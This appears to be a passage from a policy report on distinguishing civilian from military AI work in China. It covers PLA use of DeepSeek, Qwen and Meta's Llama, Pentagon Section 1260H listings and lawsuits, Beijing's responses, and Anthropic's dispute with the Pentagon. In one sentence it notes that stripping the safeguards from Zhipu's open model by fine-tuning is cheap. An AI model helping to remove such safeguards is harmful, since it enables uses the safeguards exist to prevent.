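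Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle in February 2025 that it said ran on DeepSeek. The unveiling came only weeks after DeepSeek's models became famous, but this timing is weak evidence of earlier cooperation because anyone could start work on the weights the day DeepSeek published them.

In other cases, researchers seem to have adapted the model themselves. Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, applied for a patent in 2025 on a method that uses DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions against small, slow targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim. The PLA laboratory that wanted chips for DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2025 apparently planned to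 run the models on its own machines.

A patent or tender does not always show whether a PLA unit relied on a contractor or downloaded the model, because a unit may buy a server from one firm, get the software from another and train the model itself. Both routes raise the same problem for an inspector. On the published evidence, nearly everything that outsiders know about the PLA and DeepSeek could have happened without the company's involvement, except for the American allegation that it provided services directly.

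### ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot built on an American model

Chinese military researchers can also use foreign models. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, published a paper on a chatbot called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), of Reuters, brought it to wider attention that November. The researchers adapted Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, for dialogue and question answering on military subjects, as GZERO Media also reported.

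Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorised". Its licence terms did not allow military applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024). But Meta could not switch off a copy on a Chinese military computer, and it had no practical means of suing a PLA institute.

Days after the Reuters report, the American armed forces could use Meta's models with the company's consent, as Meyer (2024) noted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. Two rival militaries therefore both had access to the same family of models, one with Meta's agreement and the other against its terms, and examining the models alone would not have shown which military Meta was helping.

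Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project, as well as from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Some of these models were proprietary. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used the outputs of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems for defence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, requires access to the outputs but not to the weights, so the source model need not be open.

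### Why a line between organisations stops working

A rule that exempts civilian laboratories and restricts military ones assumes that a laboratory's work stays with the kind of user it serves. That assumption fails when a laboratory publishes its model, because anyone can then use it. DeepSeek could truthfully tell an inspector that it is an entirely civilian company, and the PLA could still be running its model in a command post.

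An inspector would also have found little to object to when DeepSeek trained its models. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote in a letter that the American chip designer Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). In a passage that LexisNexis carries, Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign of any military use in 2024, when Nvidia gave the help, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner. Nvidia's engineers knew a good deal about how DeepSeek trained its models.

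Once a developer has published a model, it may know no more than anyone else about who uses it. Luong counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and people can make further versions without uploading them. The American company Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said that they had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit can use Qwen on the same terms, and Alibaba would have no customer record of the unit or of Airbnb.

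The American government also has trouble identifying DeepSeek's models in its own software. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) welcomed the order, and Beijing objected to it the next day. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. These products are hard to find because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, a user can download a model once, adapt it and rename it. The committees' chairmen have asked for a standard that would let buyers identify the model inside a product. If American agencies need a new standard to find DeepSeek in their own software,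 a foreign inspector is unlikely to find it on an isolated PLA network.

McFaul and Bresnick draw a different policy conclusion from the same facts. Commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models, and the PLA adopts them. They argue that slowing those laboratories by restricting their access to computing power would also slow the PLA. The argument is consistent, but it treats all advanced civilian work as a military input, which leaves no distinction between civilian and military AI. By the same reasoning, it would also count against Meta, whose Llama reached PLA researchers by the same route. It could not be the basis for an agreement that permitted civilian training.

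### Looking for real cooperation

Publishing a model hides what users do with it, but not everything its developer does. A company that works with the PLA may sign a support contract, train a version on data the PLA supplies, or provide a model it has not released, whereas a company whose model the PLA merely downloaded does none of these things. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that a company's choice of partners and the terms on which it deploys its models affect how others judge its intent. On this view, inspectors should ask about the developer's own actions and disregard the fact that a PLA unit has its software.

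The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese military writers who praised DeepSeek's low computing needs. It also found some who complained of unstable outputs, including over-aggressive target assignments, and of tests on samples too small to trust. Others feared tampering and data leaks. The engineers who built a model are well placed to correct its faults, so working with them directly would be useful to the PLA even when the model's weights are freely available.

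Support contracts are the least informative sign. Firms such as Shanxi 100 Trust already sell installation services and hardware, so the PLA can get help without going to the developer. A contract may also be harmless. If DeepSeek helped a military hospital organize its patient records, inspectors would have to decide whether that made DeepSeek a military company. The most concerning contracts are the least likely to appear in public, because the PLA classifies some purchases and awards others by invitation.

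Custom training would be stronger evidence, since the developer would have to handle military data or work towards a military specification. But the PLA can do much of this work itself. ChatBIT's makers adapted a published Meta model without the company's help, and Recorded Future judged that the PLA and the defence industry were probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, can be cheap. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A military institute that can afford the work has good reason to keep its data away from a commercial laboratory. An inspector who found no military training run at DeepSeek would still not know what PLA institutes had done with its models.

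Access to unreleased models is the best sign of the three. The PLA cannot download a model its developer has not published, so the developer must have supplied it unless someone stole it. This sign is less useful when Chinese companies publish models close to their best, because the PLA then gains little from private access. That may be changing. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and the Jamestown Foundation sees signals that Beijing will govern open-weight models in tiers. If the strongest models stay private, a PLA unit that wants one will have to deal with the company that made it.

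Inspectors could then look for specific evidence, such as a military account in the developer's access logs. But the company keeps those logs, and it can also hand over the weights on a disk without creating an account.

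## Alibaba and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, although Alibaba has no record when a PLA unit downloads one of its Qwen models. The list is a practical attempt to separate civilian from military organisations. Officials have to publish a reason for each listing, and companies can challenge those reasons in court, so outsiders can see some of the evidence and how courts judged it.

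### What counts as a Chinese military company

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies in 1998, meaning mainly firms that the PLA owned or controlled. It widened the definition in 2004 and started the present list in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Section 1260H applies only to companies that do business, such as manufacturing or selling services, and that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. To be listed, a company must also meet one of two tests.

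The ownership test covers companies that belong to the PLA, the police, the intelligence services or certain government bodies, or that act for them. Since December 2024 it has also covered companies only "affiliated with" one of these bodies, a term Congress defined as "in close formal or informal association". Two of the bodies are civilian. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates China's telecommunications, electronics and internet companies. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) manages the central government's holdings in state enterprises.

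Under the contributor test, a company can count as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" in several ways. It may have knowingly received government help through science and technology programmes linked to military industrial planning, be affiliated with MIIT, the PLA or some other bodies, or have premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. The 2024 amendments added official titles such as "Single Champion", which the Chinese government gives to manufacturers that lead a narrow market. Two of the criteria in the 2021 act, holding a Chinese licence to produce military equipment and advertising on military procurement platforms, were much closer to military business.

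The main legal dispute is over the meaning of "contributor". On a broad reading, a company that meets any one of the criteria is automatically a contributor, even if it has never supplied anything the armed forces use. On a narrow reading, the Pentagon must also show that the company contributes to China's defence industry. A district judge adopted the narrow reading in 2025. The federal appeals court in Washington later assumed that reading without deciding whether it was correct, because both sides in the case accepted it.

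### What listing does, and how the Entity List differs

Listing mostly limits what the American government can buy and does not stop American companies from trading with the firm. The Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 2027 it also cannot buy their goods or services through other suppliers (The Next Web, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list*, 2026). The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy have their own restrictions. Another rule, also in force since 30 June, bars the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also represent a listed firm.

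The list began as a report to Congress, which has since attached other consequences to it. Federal agencies will have to avoid contractors that use equipment or services from certain listed biotechnology companies. The president must also report every two years on whether listed companies qualify for a separate Treasury list that restricts American investment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

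The Commerce Department's Entity List instead limits what a foreign organisation can receive from the United States. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation when it finds that the organisation's activities threaten American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. The organisation does not need to operate in the United States. Commerce added the AI developer Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu rejected the finding.

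Commerce's stated reason for listing Zhipu concerns the company's own work, which bears more directly on military activity than a link to a ministry would. But Commerce did not publicly identify a contract, a PLA unit or a weapon. "Advanced AI research" that helps modernise the armed forces could describe the work of almost any leading laboratory in China, whose policy is to share civilian research with the military. The more specific public evidence, the reported visits by people associated with a PLA cyber unit, came out almost two years later. Entity List decisions are also harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the statute that companies normally use to contest an agency's reasoning. The Section 1260H list has no such exemption, which is why much more is known about how officials compiled it.

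### How Alibaba came to be on the list

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba denied the allegations. If the memo was right, Alibaba's work for the PLA went well beyond publishing models that a military unit could download.

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new Section 1260H list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it about an hour later without explanation. It issued a revised list on 8 June, weeks after President Trump had met Xi in Beijing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) reports that the two versions were largely the same, but that the June list restored two memory-chip makers the February version had dropped, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies.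 There is no public evidence that either chip maker's relationship with the PLA changed between the two versions.

The June list names 188 entities, compared with 134 the year before and 20 under the earlier law. The law firm WilmerHale counted 65 additions in its client note *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), so about 11 names must have come off. The new names included Alibaba, the search and AI company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so the Pentagon had now named three of China's most prominent AI companies.

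Since the 2024 amendments, the Pentagon has had to publish a justification for each entry. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) justifies most entries in one or two sentences. The table compares four of the new entries with the one for China Electronics Technology Group, one of the biggest contract winners in the CSET study.

| Company | Main business | Stated ownership or affiliation | Stated reason for calling it a contributor |
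|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Online retail, cloud computing | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| **Baidu** | Search, AI | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| **BYD** | Electric vehicles | Affiliated with SASAC, indirectly with MIIT | Affiliated with MIIT; in or affiliated with a fusion zone |
| **Unitree** | Robots | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC | "Little Giant" title |
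| **China Electronics Technology Group** | Defence and civilian electronics | Owned and controlled by SASAC; affiliated with MIIT, the defence industry regulator and, indirectly, the PLA | Affiliated with MIIT, the defence industry regulator and the PLA |

"Little Giant" is a government title for small, specialised firms. The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the company's name. Neither mentions the PLA, a contract, a product or a model, or describes the nature of the affiliation with MIIT. Alibaba's entry also omits the allegation in the White House memo. The Pentagon may have further evidence, because it sends Congress a classified version of the list, but the published grounds would also apply to a company that had never dealt with the armed forces.

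Alibaba and Baidu both rejected the listing. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless", according to Space War's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*, a copy of an AFP report. Alibaba said it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy. On 23 June it sued the Pentagon in a federal court in San Jose, California. It argued that its board members had no military affiliation and that it built its products for retail, logistics and business computing. It also claimed that the Pentagon had violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to Dang (2026), *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

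The free-speech claim concerned lobbying. The new rule made lobbying firms choose between listed Chinese companies and American defence contractors, so all of Alibaba's lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew. In July the judge, Eumi K. Lee, ordered a temporary reprieve that both sides had agreed on (O'Keeffe, *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist*, 2026). On 26 October she ordered the government to stop enforcing the rule against companies that lobby for Alibaba (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026). The order let Alibaba hire lobbyists again but did not settle whether it belonged on the list.

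### What the courts have accepted and rejected

Other companies' cases are further along. They show how a judge might treat Alibaba's entry.

| Company | Main business | Rulings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xiaomi** | Phones | Won an injunction, March 2021 | Removed, May 2021 |
| **Hesai** | Laser sensors for cars | Lost, July 2025; won on appeal, August 2026 | Still listed while the Pentagon reconsiders |
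| **DJI** | Drones | Lost, September 2025; won in part on appeal, August 2026 | Still listed while a lower court reconsiders |
| **WuXi AppTec** | Drug research services | Won an injunction, August 2026 | Listing has no effect while the case continues |

The Pentagon listed Xiaomi in January 2021 under the older law, when a listing also barred Americans from buying a company's shares. It based the listing mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to the company's founder for serving the country as an entrepreneur. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing in March, writing that the Pentagon's errors did "not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness" of its decision-making. The government soon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

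DJI's case shows that a state award can also be enough. In December 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers. The Pentagon counted the agency as part of the military planning apparatus because it also plans economic matters for the national defence mobilisation commission. A news article in the record reported that the status brought cash subsidies, tax benefits and support from state funds. The Pentagon concluded from this that DJI was knowingly receiving help through a military planning programme.

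Three D.C. Circuit judges accepted that conclusion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). DJI said it had never received help through the title, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that it had. Courts ask only whether a reasonable person could reach the agency's conclusion on the evidence, not whether it is right. None of the evidence on this point involved selling a drone to an army. DJI also said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan held the same title and were not on the list. The judges said the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That rule is sensible for a court, but it makes a company's absence from the list weak evidence that it differs from the companies on it.

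The appeal judges sided with DJI on the question of contribution. Officials had blacked out all the text in the section of the Pentagon's report headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The lower court had relied instead on the government's arguments and other parts of the report. White & Case, a law firm, noted that the lower court had pointed to the clear military applications of DJI's technology. The appeal judges ruled that a court cannot supply an agency's reasons for it, and sent the case back so that the lower court could read the classified version.

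Alibaba's entry may have a similar weakness. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT, but does not specify what it contributes. Under the narrow reading of the law, the Pentagon will have to show a contribution, perhaps with classified evidence, while under the broad reading the affiliation could be enough.

Hesai won on procedural grounds. The Pentagon first listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued. According to WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, government lawyers reportedly concluded in August 2024 that they could not win. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with new evidence. At a hearing in March 2026, the appeal judges questioned the government's broad interpretation of "contributor". The D.C. Circuit's August decision, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*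 (2026), did not rule on that interpretation, but held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it.

The government had argued that advance notice would help companies hide their links to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms or concealing their owners. The judges thought this unlikely for Hesai, which is publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was investigating it. The concern is more serious for small private suppliers, which can change their names and owners much more easily. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would face the same conflict between giving a company a fair hearing and giving it time to hide evidence.

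The WuXi AppTec case gives the closest view of how officials reached a decision. The published justification was one sentence, which said that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the PLA and with SASTIND, the regulator of China's defence industry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found mistakes in all three grounds. The justification was based on an internal report, parts of which the company first saw during the lawsuit. Alibaba's entry is presumably based on a similar report.

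On ownership, the report stated that a state aircraft maker's fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec, but the sources showed that WuXi AppTec's shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi AppTec calculated that the fund had owned about 0.001 percent of the company. On affiliation, the report described drug studies that WuXi AppTec had run with universities that SASTIND supervises, and another with a PLA hospital. The source, a Chinese table of approvals for clinical studies at hospitals, listed WuXi AppTec only as a third-party laboratory. Other organisations, mostly drug companies, had applied for the approvals.

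The same table included the University of Michigan, which had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. The judge pointed out that by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company. He also doubted that the law covers indirect affiliation, since the words "directly or indirectly" most naturally apply only to ownership and control. The question matters for Alibaba because its only stated link to SASAC is an indirect affiliation, but he did not decide it, and the judge in California does not have to follow him.

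WuXi AppTec won a temporary order. The judge found that the Pentagon's stated reasons did not match its evidence, but he did not find that the company had no military ties. In June 2026 WilmerHale wrote that the department had successfully defended its Section 1260H listings under administrative law. By the end of August the department had lost at least part of three cases. Even so, Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that represented DJI, acknowledged that both DJI and Hesai were still on the list.

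### Civilian companies on the list

The Pentagon's list could wrongly include civilian companies or miss companies that work for the armed forces. The first error is likely because, under Section 1260H, a subsidised factory, an address in a designated zone or a close relationship with a regulator can count against a company. All three are common in China, where the state subsidises and directs a large part of industry. Almost every big Chinese internet company has to deal with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), so if that counted as "close formal or informal association", the test would not separate Alibaba from most of its competitors. Nobody can measure this error precisely, because there is no reliable record of which Chinese companies are purely civilian.

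The list also doesn't show how involved each company is with the military, so a reader cannot tell whether a company earns most of its money from the PLA or has never sold it anything. Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which makes the country's fighter aircraft, appears under the same heading as Alibaba, and its entry includes Cirrus, an American maker of light private planes that it owns.

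Some of these companies may still do military work, even if the Pentagon's published reasons for listing them are weak. The White House memo may have been correct about Alibaba, and a drone company can supply an army through dealers. Baidu's joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group would be far better evidence than an affiliation with MIIT, but it is not in Baidu's entry. Since the published reasons do not describe military work, an outsider trying to check them would not know what to look for.

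Some mistaken listings may be tolerable given the list's present purpose. Its main legal effects are on American government spending, and the government can reasonably choose not to buy from a company it distrusts. The costs to the companies can still be large. Within ten days of WuXi AppTec's listing, customers were asking about its status, and some soon paused or cancelled projects before any court had reviewed the listing.

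The same error would matter more in an agreement that let civilian laboratories train AI models but restricted military laboratories. If the agreement used the Section 1260H list to tell them apart, every training run at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would count as military, including one for a shopping assistant. The agreement would then restrict many of the companies it was supposed to leave alone. China would not accept that, and it could cite the WuXi AppTec ruling as proof that the list contains errors.

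### Military suppliers that the list misses

The evidence for the second error is stronger. American sanctions do not cover the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors in the CSET study, although their names were in public notices. The study's 1,560 contract winners are more than eight times the number of organisations on the June 2026 list, which also includes airlines, builders, shipping companies and others that have nothing to do with AI.

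The law explains part of the gap. Section 1260H applies only to companies that operate in the United States, so the Pentagon cannot list a software firm that sells only to Chinese buyers, however much it sells to the PLA. Universities are also a poor fit for a law about manufacturers and service companies, although some supply the PLA. The Entity List can include both kinds of organization, but officials have to find them first. A supplier can also separate from a listed parent, as iFlytek Digital did.

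These omissions are understandable, because Congress designed the Section 1260H list to warn Americans about companies they might deal with, not to count the PLA's suppliers. A verification regime would need to count them, because even a small supplier could get a powerful model from a larger company and adapt it for the PLA without the larger company appearing in a contract notice.

Officials could base the list on contracts instead of affiliations. A company would count as military if it had won a PLA contract above a certain value, and the PLA's published notices would be the evidence. This would remove companies listed only because of a subsidy or an address, and it would add many of the suppliers that CSET found. It would also miss classified work and give the PLA a reason to stop publishing the notices. A low threshold would include universities with a few small contracts, while a high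 one would leave out most private suppliers.

Whatever the threshold, the rule would still classify each company as a whole. If Alibaba had one military contract, listing the company would restrict all its other work too, and not listing it would leave the contract unrestricted.

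## How Beijing answers inquiries into its firms

When contracts and lists leave a company's military ties in doubt, outsiders can ask its government. Journalists have asked Beijing after each American accusation, and their questions are the closest public equivalent to a formal inquiry. Chinese officials have denied the allegations, accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, called its lists discriminatory, and argued that every country joins its civilian and defence industries, but they have said little about what the companies do for the PLA.

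### Denials of the facts

On 26 June 2025, China's Defence Ministry responded on DeepSeek's behalf. Its spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, objected to "any slander and smear against the Chinese side", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025), a short article in the state-run China Daily. Despite the headline, Zhang's reported reply did not address an American official's claims that DeepSeek had provided services to PLA research institutes and was mentioned in procurement records. The ministry could easily have checked the records, since the PLA publishes its own purchasing notices. Zhang could also have said that army units download DeepSeek's free models without the company's help, which would have been consistent with the public evidence and would have helped the company.

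The Foreign Ministry's reply about Alibaba was more specific, but it addressed data collection rather than support for the military. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2025* (2025) records a Bloomberg reporter's question about the White House memo on Alibaba's alleged technology support for the PLA. Mao said that the company had already responded and that the government had "never asked and will never ask" any company to collect or store data "against laws".

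The reporter had asked about technology support, but Mao's denial covered only illegal requests for data. The National Intelligence Law requires companies to support intelligence work, so a request under that law would not be "against laws". Her statement could therefore be true even if the memo were accurate.

A White House memo reportedly accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese government and the PLA AI services and customer data, including internet addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records. Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the report "a complete distortion of facts", and Alibaba called the allegations "complete nonsense", according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). Liu did not say which claims were false, and the White House had not published its evidence.

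One older reply did make a checkable claim. In January 2021 the Pentagon added nine firms to its earlier list, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the state aircraft manufacturer COMAC. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *MOFCOM Spokesperson on US Government Adding Nine Chinese Enterprises* that these famous brands made home electronics, appliances and civil aircraft. Xiaomi's lawsuit soon showed that the Pentagon's evidence against it was weak. But a description of a company's main products does not rule out military customers, since many of the PLA's AI suppliers also sell ordinary commercial software.

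Chinese officials can be blunt in rejecting accusations. In April 2026, after American officials accused China of copying AI laboratories' intellectual property, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). That dispute did not concern military work.

### Objections to the lists

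Chinese officials have mostly answered the Section 1260H list by criticising the United States. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and drawing up discriminatory lists (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026*, 2026). The Chinese embassy had made the same complaint a day earlier and said that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries where they do business (AP, *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD and Baidu to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026).

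The embassy used almost the same sentences as Lin had in December 2025, when a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about an American decision to block approvals of new DJI drones. The drone decision was about the risk that foreign equipment posed inside the United States, while the Pentagon's list was about companies' ties to the Chinese armed forces. Because the answer fits both accusations equally well, it doesn't help an outsider judge either one.

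The Commerce Ministry's statement on the list, released on 13 June, was longer but no more specific about the companies. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Department of War’s Inclusion*, the ministry complained that Washington had ignored the consensus that Trump and Xi reached in Beijing, warned of damage to supply chains and threatened countermeasures. It repeated the "overstretching" charge in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Department of War Adding Certain Chinese Research Institutions*, after the Pentagon updated a separate list of foreign research institutions in July.

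The charge has some merit, because the Pentagon published thin grounds for listing Alibaba. Beijing could have argued the point by explaining what MIIT, the ministry named in Alibaba's entry, does with the company and whether it does the same with every large internet company, but none of the June statements did so. Perhaps officials thought a detailed answer would concede Washington's right to ask. They may also have preferred to leave the evidence to the companies' lawyers.

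On 22 June, China's Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations, including a company called Aveox. The Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. A client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), called these measures a likely response to the Section 1260H list. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) confirmed three days later that they were, and also cited national security and non-proliferation.

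The ministry said it chose its targets because they were "all military-related enterprises". In that answer it did not say how it had decided this or how much military business a firm needed to qualify. Like the Pentagon, it had classified whole organisations. The Pentagon at least gave Alibaba a published reason that the company could challenge in court.

### Fusion as something every country does

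Other replies defend fusion itself. In December 2020 Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called it a common international practice, according to Xinhua's *China slams US remarks against military-civilian integration policy* (2020). She said that the United States had practiced it since before the First World War and named Lockheed Martin, the arms and aerospace company, as a product of it. She said Washington was forbidding others to do what it did itself.

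Hua repeated the argument a month later, when a reporter asked about suggestions that China might make American companies disclose their military connections. She promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese firms, but Global Times' *China opposes US' insidious attack on civilian-military integration* (2021) does not record a direct answer on disclosure.

Unlike the denials, this argument accepts that civilian firms work with the armed forces. American officials reject the comparison. In *The PRC's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy Is a Global Security Threat* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, called fusion "nothing like what normal countries do". The history gives Beijing some support, however. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes Chinese planners as adapting American approaches.

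A better comparison for Alibaba is an American firm that serves millions of civilians and also sells to the Pentagon, since Lockheed Martin is openly a defence contractor. An inspector would have the same difficulty telling civilian from military work however common it is for firms to do both.

Officials describe fusion differently at home, where its place in the party's constitution gives it a much higher status than a common international practice. In English, Xinhua called China's policy "military-civilian integration" and put "military-civil fusion" in quotation marks when Hua applied it to the United States. Both phrases translate the same Chinese term. Asia Times suggests that Beijing may have toned down the language of the current five-year plan to remove an irritant in relations with Washington.

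### The Pentagon and American AI laboratories

Beijing's comparison has become stronger since Hua made it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic had a contract worth $200 million and was the first company to put a leading model on classified government networks. Anthropic's Claude became the Pentagon's most widely deployed model of its kind, and staff used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

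The American military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited by Asia Times. Asia Times also cites an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies who said that a targeting system that included Claude helped American forces strike 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the war with Iran.

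There is no public evidence of the PLA using a Chinese laboratory's model on this scale. The PLA hides more than the Pentagon does, so the lack of evidence does not prove that it uses AI less. But a Chinese official could fairly say that an American laboratory's role in war is better documented than any Chinese laboratory's.

In March 2026, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Pentagon talks with AI companies on scanning China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. She replied that Washington "even asks major tech companies" to serve its military targets directly, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

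If an agreement between the two countries counted a laboratory as military when it had a published military contract, all four American companies would be military and DeepSeek, with no known contract, would be civilian. The rule would penalise the country that disclosed more, so Washington would be unlikely to accept it.

### Whether an American firm can refuse

American officials and analysts often reply that a company in the United States can turn the military down and take the government to court. Anthropic did both in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, summoned the company in late February and set a deadline. Military officials threatened to use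 a Cold War law to force it to comply, according to Ford's *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026), written for the German broadcaster DW. A day before the deadline, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune (2026).

The US government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. It also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures and calls the government's record for them "slim".

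Anthropic had to fight in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. The results differed:

| Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal district court, California** | For Anthropic: temporary order in March 2026, final ruling in August | Found the label and the wider bans to be unlawful |
| **Federal appeals court, Washington** | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in September 2026 | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

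Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the California judge called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that the company might redesign Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered authorised. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that Anthropic was considering further review.

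The American reply therefore holds, though Anthropic suffered for refusing. It kept its limits, made the dispute public and won one of its two cases, but officials threatened to compel it and then punished it, and it lost its military business. Asia Times cites a researcher who found that American forces still used Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran. This may not have broken Anthropic's rules, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons but let human commanders take advice from a model.

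The Cipher Brief overstates both sides of the contrast when it claims that China can set its technology companies to military work tomorrow while the United States would first have to pass a bill. Licensing rules and commercial reluctance have kept most Chinese firms out of defence work, and the American officials who threatened Anthropic relied on an existing law.

Chinese commentators saw the dispute as confirmation that Washington does what it accuses Beijing of doing. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found writers asking how anyone could trust American AI if the US government can compel access to it. Americans have long asked the same about Chinese companies because of China's National Intelligence Law.

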